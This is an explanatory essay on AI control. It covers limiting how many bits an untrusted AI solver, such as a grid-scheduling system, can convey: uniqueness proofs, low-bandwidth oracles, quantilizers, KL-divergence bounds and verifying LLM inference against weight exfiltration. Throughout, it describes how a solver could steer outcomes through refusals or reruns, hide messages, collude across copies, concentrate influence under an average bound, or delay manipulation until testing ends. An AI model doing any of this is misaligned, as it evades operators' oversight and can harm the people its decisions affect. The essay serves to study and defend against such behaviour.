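In the 20-job case, the company could write the program itself, so it would not need an untrusted solver. Uniqueness proofs are most useful for problems where the proof is hard to find but easy to check. Many grid-scheduling problems seem too hard even for this approach, so operators often settle for a nearly optimal schedule.

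The checker also has to be free of exploitable errors. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter said that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 500-line checker has about a 5% chance of containing an error, though most errors would not let a false proof through. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not make a reliable checker impossible, though other commenters argued over whether it does. The theorem shows that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given system, but a checker only has to verify the proof it is given.

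### When the system declines to answer

Answering or declining conveys only one bit each time, but a solver that does so once a month can produce 4,096 different patterns in a year. The choice can also influence the work directly. If the company uses its planners' own schedule whenever the solver declines, the solver determines which months follow its schedule.

Asking again after a refusal is much riskier. If the company renumbers the jobs and reruns the solver each time it refuses, the solver can keep refusing until it gets a schedule it favours. With 1,024 attempts, it has 10 bits of choice instead of one. To keep the limit at one bit, the company has to decide in advance how it will handle a refusal without asking again.

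Christiano's protocol punishes refusals to discourage them, and the company could similarly give the solver a lower score whenever it declines to answer. This would give an honest solver a reason to keep searching, but the company still couldn't tell whether the solver declined because the problem was hard or because it was withholding an answer.

### Exact optima and flawed specifications

A unique answer can still be harmful. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* warns that a typical solution to the stated problem might be disastrous, and gives the example that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Requiring a unique answer prevents the AI system from choosing a rare harmful one, but it doesn't help if most answers are harmful.

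The rule that makes the answer unique can also make harm more likely. The simplest such rule requires the schedule with the lowest calculated cost, even if that cost is lowest only because of an error in the formula. Suppose that on each of the ten nights the company can either run an old spare transformer, which the formula counts as free, or hire a generator for £500. Running the spare actually causes £2,000 of wear a night. The schedule with the lowest calculated cost, £100,000, uses the spare every night. If the company accepts schedules with a calculated cost up to 5% higher, any mixture of the two is acceptable, and a schedule picked at random would use the spare on about five nights.

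| Schedule | Cost by the formula | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, spare every night | £100,000 | £120,000 |
| Random pick within 5%, on average | £102,500 | £112,500 |
| Generator every night | £105,000 | £105,000 |

The random pick is £7,500 cheaper than the exact optimum because it exploits the error less. But the tolerance also gives the solver more options, and a solver that doesn't pick at random could still use the spare every night.

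This tension hardly arises in mathematics. The rules for a valid proof are precise, so asking for the shortest proof doesn't exploit a gap between what people wrote and what they meant. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that specifications for the real world will always have such gaps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that engineers can specify safety separately from performance by listing the states that the system must not enter. They can also keep a simple backup controller and verify only that it could still take over and return the system to safety.

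Under this approach, the error about the spare transformer costs the company money but doesn't cause a blackout. Errors in the safety limits are more dangerous. Safety margins usually cost money, so the cheapest schedule tends to run up to the limits. If the engineers required 30 minutes of backup power when the region needs 40, the exact optimum will probably provide little more than 30.

Christiano's random constraints could in principle combine a unique answer with a tolerant specification. About 51 constraints would reduce the 2.4 quadrillion passing schedules to roughly one, which would be a random pick instead of an extreme case. But the solver would have to find it, and a schedule that meets dozens of arbitrary extra constraints is probably much harder to find than a cheap one. If the solver gave up after 40 constraints, about 2,200 schedules would remain, which is 11 bits of choice,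 and the company couldn't tell whether the solver had done its best.

### How much useful work could qualify

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI systems only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. Nobody in the discussion offered an estimate. Another commenter complained that advocates cite the dangers of AI in general to show that the approach is important, but consider only well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible.

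Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was far more optimistic. He argued in the same discussion that an AI system that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well as one that pursues its own goals. His claim is about correctness, but a task can have a million provably correct solutions. The claim also assumes that people can write the specification.

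Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the pessimistic case as a dialogue. Alice keeps restricting an imaginary AI system until it can only try to prove theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and the operators then destroy the system. Bob accepts that this might be safe but objects that the system is now useless for protecting the world from other AI systems. He says most of the work in his field is thinking of the right theorems, and having them proved on request would have saved perhaps a month. When Alice suggests letting the system propose theorems too, Bob replies that this would restore the rich output channel she had just removed.

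Bob judges the system by whether it could save the world, but a grid company needs far less than that. A comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* compares Alice's machine to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of choices satisfies a list of logical conditions. Engineers can express many scheduling and design problems in this form, so even yes-or-no answers would be useful.

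The company could also ask the solver for a fact about the problem instead of a plan, such as the lowest possible cost, which is a single number even if many schedules achieve it. If the solver proves that no passing schedule costs less than £100,000 and the company's planners have written one that costs £101,000, they know they could save at most £1,000 more. The planners would still choose the schedule, so the solver would not decide which jobs came first.

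## Limiting how many bits an output can carry

An AI system that must either give a provably unique answer or decline conveys at most one bit. Most useful questions have several acceptable answers, so a company that wants help with them has to let the system choose. The company can still limit that choice by shortening the list of possible outputs or by leaving most of the selection to chance.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

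Besides the counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may only choose from a list of permitted answers. People read every answer, so the oracle could gain by influencing them. But a list of m answers lets it convey at most log₂ m bits, and the designers try to make sure no answer on the list is dangerous.

The grid company's planners could write the list themselves, for example by drawing up 32 maintenance schedules that pass the checks and letting the oracle pick one, which takes 5 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest allowing more general answers by estimating the length K of the shortest harmful message and permitting every shorter message. Nobody then has to read the whole list in advance, but the method's safety depends entirely on the estimate of K.

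The oracle earns its reward after people have acted on the answer. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle names the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. If |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the actual rank of the company it named, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

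A funder could also ask the oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder would then fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. That gives the oracle a reason to please the judges, but it can do so only through its choice of project.

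### When naming an answer makes it true

A low-bandwidth oracle can give an answer that becomes correct because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one:

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

"arg max" is the answer o′ with the highest expected reward, and ∅ is a blank answer. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle gave a blank answer, and the right side is the one that scores best once people react to it.

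Suppose the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 6%, 5% and 1% without a forecast. When the oracle names one of the companies, investors buy its shares, which raises their price further.

| Extra rise for the named company | Companies the oracle could name and be right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | A |
| 2 points | A or B |
| 6 points | A, B or C |

The question is top answer preserving only in the first row. In the last row, the oracle decides which company does best, even though its answer carries only 1.6 bits and every company on the list looks harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask.

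### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose one of a power line's 1,024 towers has a fault, and the line's operator is confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Naming the faulty tower takes 10 bits, so the operator might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the tower's number and a second oracle for the last 5. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but together they form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has shown that all of those are safe.

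If the company can't score either oracle's half until it has both, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both gain if that message persuades somebody to release them. An oracle that maximised its total reward over several questions could do the same alone, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that its reward depend only on its next answer.

One recommendation is to break a question into parts that people can check one at a time. The first 5 bits of the tower's number identify a stretch of 32 towers. The crew can test that stretch, reward the first oracle and shut it down before anyone consults the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from the combined message, and the second can only choose among the 32 ways to complete it.

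### A daily budget

Dalrymple has suggested a similar limit for tasks with many solutions. He would first remove differences that don't affect behaviour, then prove an upper limit on the number of distinct behaviours that satisfy the specification. He wants to keep the flow of information to people, insecure computer systems and DNA synthesis very low, at "maybe 2 bits per day".

Two bits allow four distinct behaviours. To enforce the limit, the verifier could require a proof that every passing output is equivalent to one of four that the solver has listed:

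For every output y, if φ(y) is true, then y is equivalent to x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄.

This extends the proof of uniqueness from one output to four. Like the uniqueness proof, it is hard to find because it has to rule out every other output.

At 2 bits a day, a solver could convey 730 bits in a year, which is about 91 characters at 8 bits each, or roughly one line of text. A code designed for English could fit several lines, because ordinary English is predictable enough to compress.

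The period over which the company counts the bits matters as much as the rate. Sorting the maintenance schedule into a canonical form left about 41 bits of choice. If unused bits carried over for a month, the solver would have about 60 bits, enough to choose any schedule that passes. The company therefore also needs a limit on each output. A limit of two bits per schedule would let the solver choose among only four of the roughly 2.2 trillion distinct schedules that pass.

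### Sampling from all the good solutions

Dalrymple expects many tasks to have too many solutions for such a cap. For these, he suggests having the AI system sample from all the good solutions instead of choosing one. He would train it as a *GFlowNet*, a neural network that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its score. If every good schedule has the same score, a perfectly trained network is equally likely to produce any of them. The random numbers would come from a certified source outside the solver's control.

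Real training is imperfect, so Dalrymple wants to limit how biased the sampling can be. Let Q be the unbiased distribution over good outputs and P the distribution that the system actually uses. The quantity to bound is the relative entropy D(P ‖ Q), also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)] over the outputs that the system produces. Cachin uses the same measure with the two distributions in the opposite order. To send a message, a system would have to use a different P for each possible message. If the divergence from Q never exceeds k bits, the reader can learn at most k bits on average from the choice of output. Dalrymple said that he had not worked out all the details of proving such a bound.

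Computing time is one obstacle. According to the discussion of his proposal, the time needed usually grows by a factor like log(1/ε), where ε is the leak the designers will accept. Cutting the leak from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth would then double the time, which is feasible, but removing it completely would take infinite time. Developers might in practice keep the leak below about one bit per sentence, according to the same discussion. A thousand sentences could still leak up to a thousand bits, so the company might be able to guarantee that a gigabyte doesn't escape, but not that a short message doesn't.

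The logarithm may also be the smaller part of the difficulty. A program that can sample evenly from all the good schedules can also find one, so sampling is at least as hard as solving the problem. Substitutes that need less computation can be badly biased, as researchers found in the kidney exchange tests when they only shuffled the order of the patients.

### Limiting each probability or the average

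A two-bit limit can have very different effects depending on what it applies to. Suppose unbiased sampling would produce some outcome A with probability p = 10⁻⁶, such as a schedule that leaves a hospital without backup power during a storm.

One rule is that the solver may not make any output more than 2ᵇ times as likely as it would be under unbiased sampling:

P(x) ≤ 2ᵇ Q(x) for every output x

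Adding this up over all the outputs that lead to A gives

P(A) ≤ 2ᵇ Q(A) = 2ᵇ p

With b = 2, the outcome has a probability of at most 4 in a million.

The other rule limits the divergence, which is an average, to D bits. If we sort the outputs into those that lead to A and those that don't, the divergence between the two groups can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions. Writing P for P(A),

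P log₂ (P / p) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − p)] ≤ D

The left side equals P log₂(1/p) − h(P), plus a small positive amount that we can drop. Here h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P, which is never more than 1 bit. Therefore

P ≤ (D + 1) / log₂ (1 / p)

For D = 2 and p = 10⁻⁶, this rough bound is 3 / 19.9, or about 15%. Solving the original inequality numerically gives about 13%. A solver can reach that figure by sampling fairly about seven times in eight and picking an output that leads to A the rest of the time.

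| Rule | Probability of the outcome in one use | Probability of at least one in 365 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sampling | 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| Each probability rises by at most 2 bits | 0.0004% | 0.15% |
| Average divergence of at most 2 bits | 13% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows differ so much because a limit on the average lets the solver concentrate its influence on a few occasions. The solver makes a bad output about 128,000 times as likely, which corresponds to 17 bits, but it picks one only 13% of the time, so the average stays at 2 bits. Even a limit of 0.01 bits on the divergence would allow a bad output with a probability of about 0.1%, more than a thousand times the unbiased rate.

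Dalrymple's divergence bound therefore works much better against long hidden messages than against rare disasters. A company worried about disasters needs the cap on each output's probability. That cap also limits the divergence, because an average can't exceed b bits if no single output does. Restricting the solver to four equally likely outputs is a special case of this cap, since the solver's choice can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of four.

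### Quantilizers and trusted random choice

The *quantilizer* enforces the cap on each probability. Jessica Taylor proposed this design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution Q, such as the way human planners choose schedules. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their probability under Q. This multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/q, so sampling from the best quarter limits the increase to a factor of 4, or 2 bits. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the planners. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring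 output.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. The pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. The paper also raises the harder problem of where trusted distributions would come from. If the planners often make a dangerous mistake, a quantilizer that copies them could make it up to 1/q times as often.

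The company can get a similar guarantee with a trusted random device. The device draws four passing schedules and the solver must choose one of them, which makes any outcome at most four times as likely as it would be with a single random draw. This works only if the device draws from all the passing schedules. If the solver supplies a thousand candidates and the device picks one at random, every candidate could have the same harmful consequence.

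If the device numbers 1,024 random schedules, the solver can give its choice with 10 bits, and the best of them will probably be in about the top thousandth. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would do about equally well. One critic concluded from this equivalence that quantilizers are a failure, because people at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found that unsatisfactory. The equivalence does mean that both methods have the same main weakness, since good performance can require many bits.

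In the maintenance example, 2.4 quadrillion schedules pass, and four million of them, or one in 600 million, cost within 1% of the minimum. To expect one of these among its random draws, the device would have to draw about 600 million passing schedules, and choosing among that many takes 29 bits. A 29-bit cap offers no protection against an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, because 2²⁹ × 10⁻⁶ is far greater than 1. If the device could draw directly from the four million cheap schedules, the company would pay at most 1% more than the minimum and the solver would have no influence, but somebody would have to build a trusted program to sample from them.

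*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers making agents optimize less strongly. It predicts that this would significantly reduce performance, because the restriction limits everything the agent plans and does, and that the method is unlikely to be worthwhile. This is a reasonable judgment about general-purpose agents. Grid scheduling may be an exception, since schedules within 1% of the minimum cost are by definition nearly as good as the best one.

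The bits allowed by a cap also add up over repeated use. A cap of 2 bits a day allows 20 bits over ten days, enough to raise a pattern's probability by a factor of about a million. A ten-day pattern that unbiased sampling would produce once in a million times could then become almost certain, even though the solver never exceeded its daily limit.

### Rerunning a language model to check its output

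In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to limit the information that can leave a computer running a language model (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). They considered an attacker who controls such a computer and could steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them a little at a time in ordinary replies to users.

Their defence relies on a language model's random choices being reproducible. The model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens, then draws one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the *seed*. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same reply. Small rounding differences between runs can change a token, but only about 2% of tokens in the experiments could have changed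 this way.

The system logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted computer randomly samples the replies and checks how plausible each token is given the seed. It checks all of a reply's tokens in a single pass, which uses the hardware about 3 to 5 times as efficiently as writing the reply, even for short texts. By contrast, a cryptographic proof that the model ran correctly would take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of LLaMA-2's size.

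To bound the leak, Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the checker would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the attacker can't send anything there without raising suspicion. If it would accept n tokens, the position can carry at most log₂ n bits. The bound also includes the occasional suspicious-looking token that an honest computer might have produced.

The researchers tested the checks on 500 prompts from real conversations, using four models and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through traffic of 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

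Checking a sample is enough to notice a large theft. At one terabyte of text a day and 2 kilobytes per message, the company sends about 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a random check of one message in 5,000 will include about a thousand of those. The check therefore takes little computation, but the company must also maintain secure logs, keep the sampling secret and protect a second computer from an attacker who has already broken into the first.

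A limit of 0.5% is useful against someone who needs a whole terabyte, but in the same example it still allows up to 5 gigabytes a day, about 20 billion times Dalrymple's budget of 2 bits. At that limit, a single 2-kilobyte reply could carry about 10 characters on average. If the receiver doesn't know the seed and the attacker is further limited, a simplified model in which 2% of positions allow a choice of two tokens gives about 10 bits for a 500-token reply. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more such positions.

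The method also can't detect influence that comes from the model itself, because it only confirms that a reply is the one the trusted copy would have produced. If the model has learned to write misleading explanations, the trusted copy will write them too. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which the model's intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights. A grid company could use the method to make sure that nobody had tampered with the solver's choices. The company would still need to draw the seed from a trusted source, because a solver that could try 1,024 seeds and pick one of the replies would regain 10 bits of choice.

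Rinberg and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by having the model choose alphabetically among plausible tokens. The same kind of fixed tie-break can make a schedule unique.

### Whether people are safe below some number of bits

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed that designers could avoid modelling human psychology by assuming that no message shorter than N bits can take control of a person's mind. This assumption still allows that long conversations can manipulate people. Under it, if each use of the AI system conveyed at most one bit, people would be safe as long as they used it no more than N times.

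The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's K is equally uncertain. The commenter suggested using the first few bits to find out how many more are safe, but this test is weak against a system that has a reason to wait. *Embedded Agency* notes that such manipulation is hard to observe when optimization is weak, partly because an adversary won't want to start until testing is over.

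Experiments on persuasion suggest that there is no minimum number of bits an output needs to influence people. A one-bit recommendation swayed clinicians in the crisis-line study, and choosing among a dozen candidate replies made a small model more persuasive in the political conversations. Neither effect came close to taking control of anyone's mind, but the results show that a value of N high enough to prevent that could still allow plenty of ordinary influence.

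The number of uses is also hard to limit. A control room that asks one yes-or-no question an hour receives 8,760 bits in a year. The commenter thought there should be separate limits for different periods, since a thousand hostile bits in one minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. Different AI systems could each have their own allowance only if they can't coordinate, which is doubtful for copies of the same system, as the discussion of Christiano's protocol showed. If one system advises a thousand operators, it may make a thousand choices that affect the same grid, even though each operator receives only one bit.

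The limit on bits also doesn't depend on what the question is about. Suppose an operator asks whether to cut power to a district of 200,000 people to protect the rest of the network. The answer takes one bit, and a wrong answer could be fatal. Under a cap of b bits, the answer can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 2ᵇ. This keeps rare outcomes rare, but it gives little protection when the alternatives are about equally likely. For example, if unbiased advice would be "yes" half the time, one bit is enough to make it "yes" every time.

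A short answer can also set off a long plan. If the company has written 16 emergency procedures, a four-bit answer can select any one of them for hundreds of people to carry out. The company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what it will do after each possible answer, and by asking only questions for which it could accept any of those actions. For decisions as serious as cutting off a district, it would need an independent check of the answer as well as a limit on its length.

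### Penalties for complexity

Dalrymple hopes that complexity penalties will discourage hidden messages in engineering designs, but this depends on how the system is trained. He argues that a GFlowNet objective would penalise *description complexity*, roughly the length of the shortest program that can produce an output. It would also penalise a system for strongly favouring some outputs over others of equal complexity.

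Sampling simpler designs more often might limit the messages they can carry. For example, a bracket with 50 irrelevant dimensions could hold a 150-bit message. Describing 50 unrelated values takes about 150 more bits than describing one value used for all 50. If the system samples each design with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᶜ, where c is its complexity in bits, a design with a particular 150-bit message would be about 2¹⁵⁰ times less likely than one with equal values. A design with a particular 2-bit message would be only about four times less likely, so the penalty is weaker for shorter messages.

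No program can calculate description complexity exactly for every possible output. Developers would have to use an approximation, such as the size of the file after compression, and the system might learn to exploit the approximation's errors.

A critic of Dalrymple's argument pointed out that people can manipulate by leaving things out, which needn't add any complexity. This objection is strong because a complexity penalty can make omission more likely. If a warning about a thin safety margin adds 80 bits to an explanation, a sampler that halves the probability for each extra bit will almost never include it. The company would have to require the warning in the specification, which brings back the problem of listing everything important in advance. Dalrymple's second penalty doesn't solve this either, because it only compares outputs of equal complexity, and an explanation without the warning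 is simpler than one with it.

The critic also doubted that reducing any simple quantity would reliably make a system safer, except perhaps in a system too restricted to be useful. Penalizing such a quantity seemed likely to remove helpful outputs too. An engineer's unusual but valuable suggestion may take as many bits to describe as a hidden message, so both would receive the same penalty.

Dalrymple wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025, modelled on "sleeper agent" studies, in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave under certain conditions and then test whether further training removes the behaviour. In this experiment, researchers would presumably train a model to hide messages in its designs and then test whether the messages survived training with a GFlowNet objective. The critic thought this was probably a good idea, but objected that a successful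 result would not guarantee safety, because it would mean only that nobody had yet found a way in which the system was unsafe. No results from such an experiment seem to have been published by October 2026. ARIA's decision in November 2025 to stop developing specialised AI systems may have removed the most obvious place to run it.
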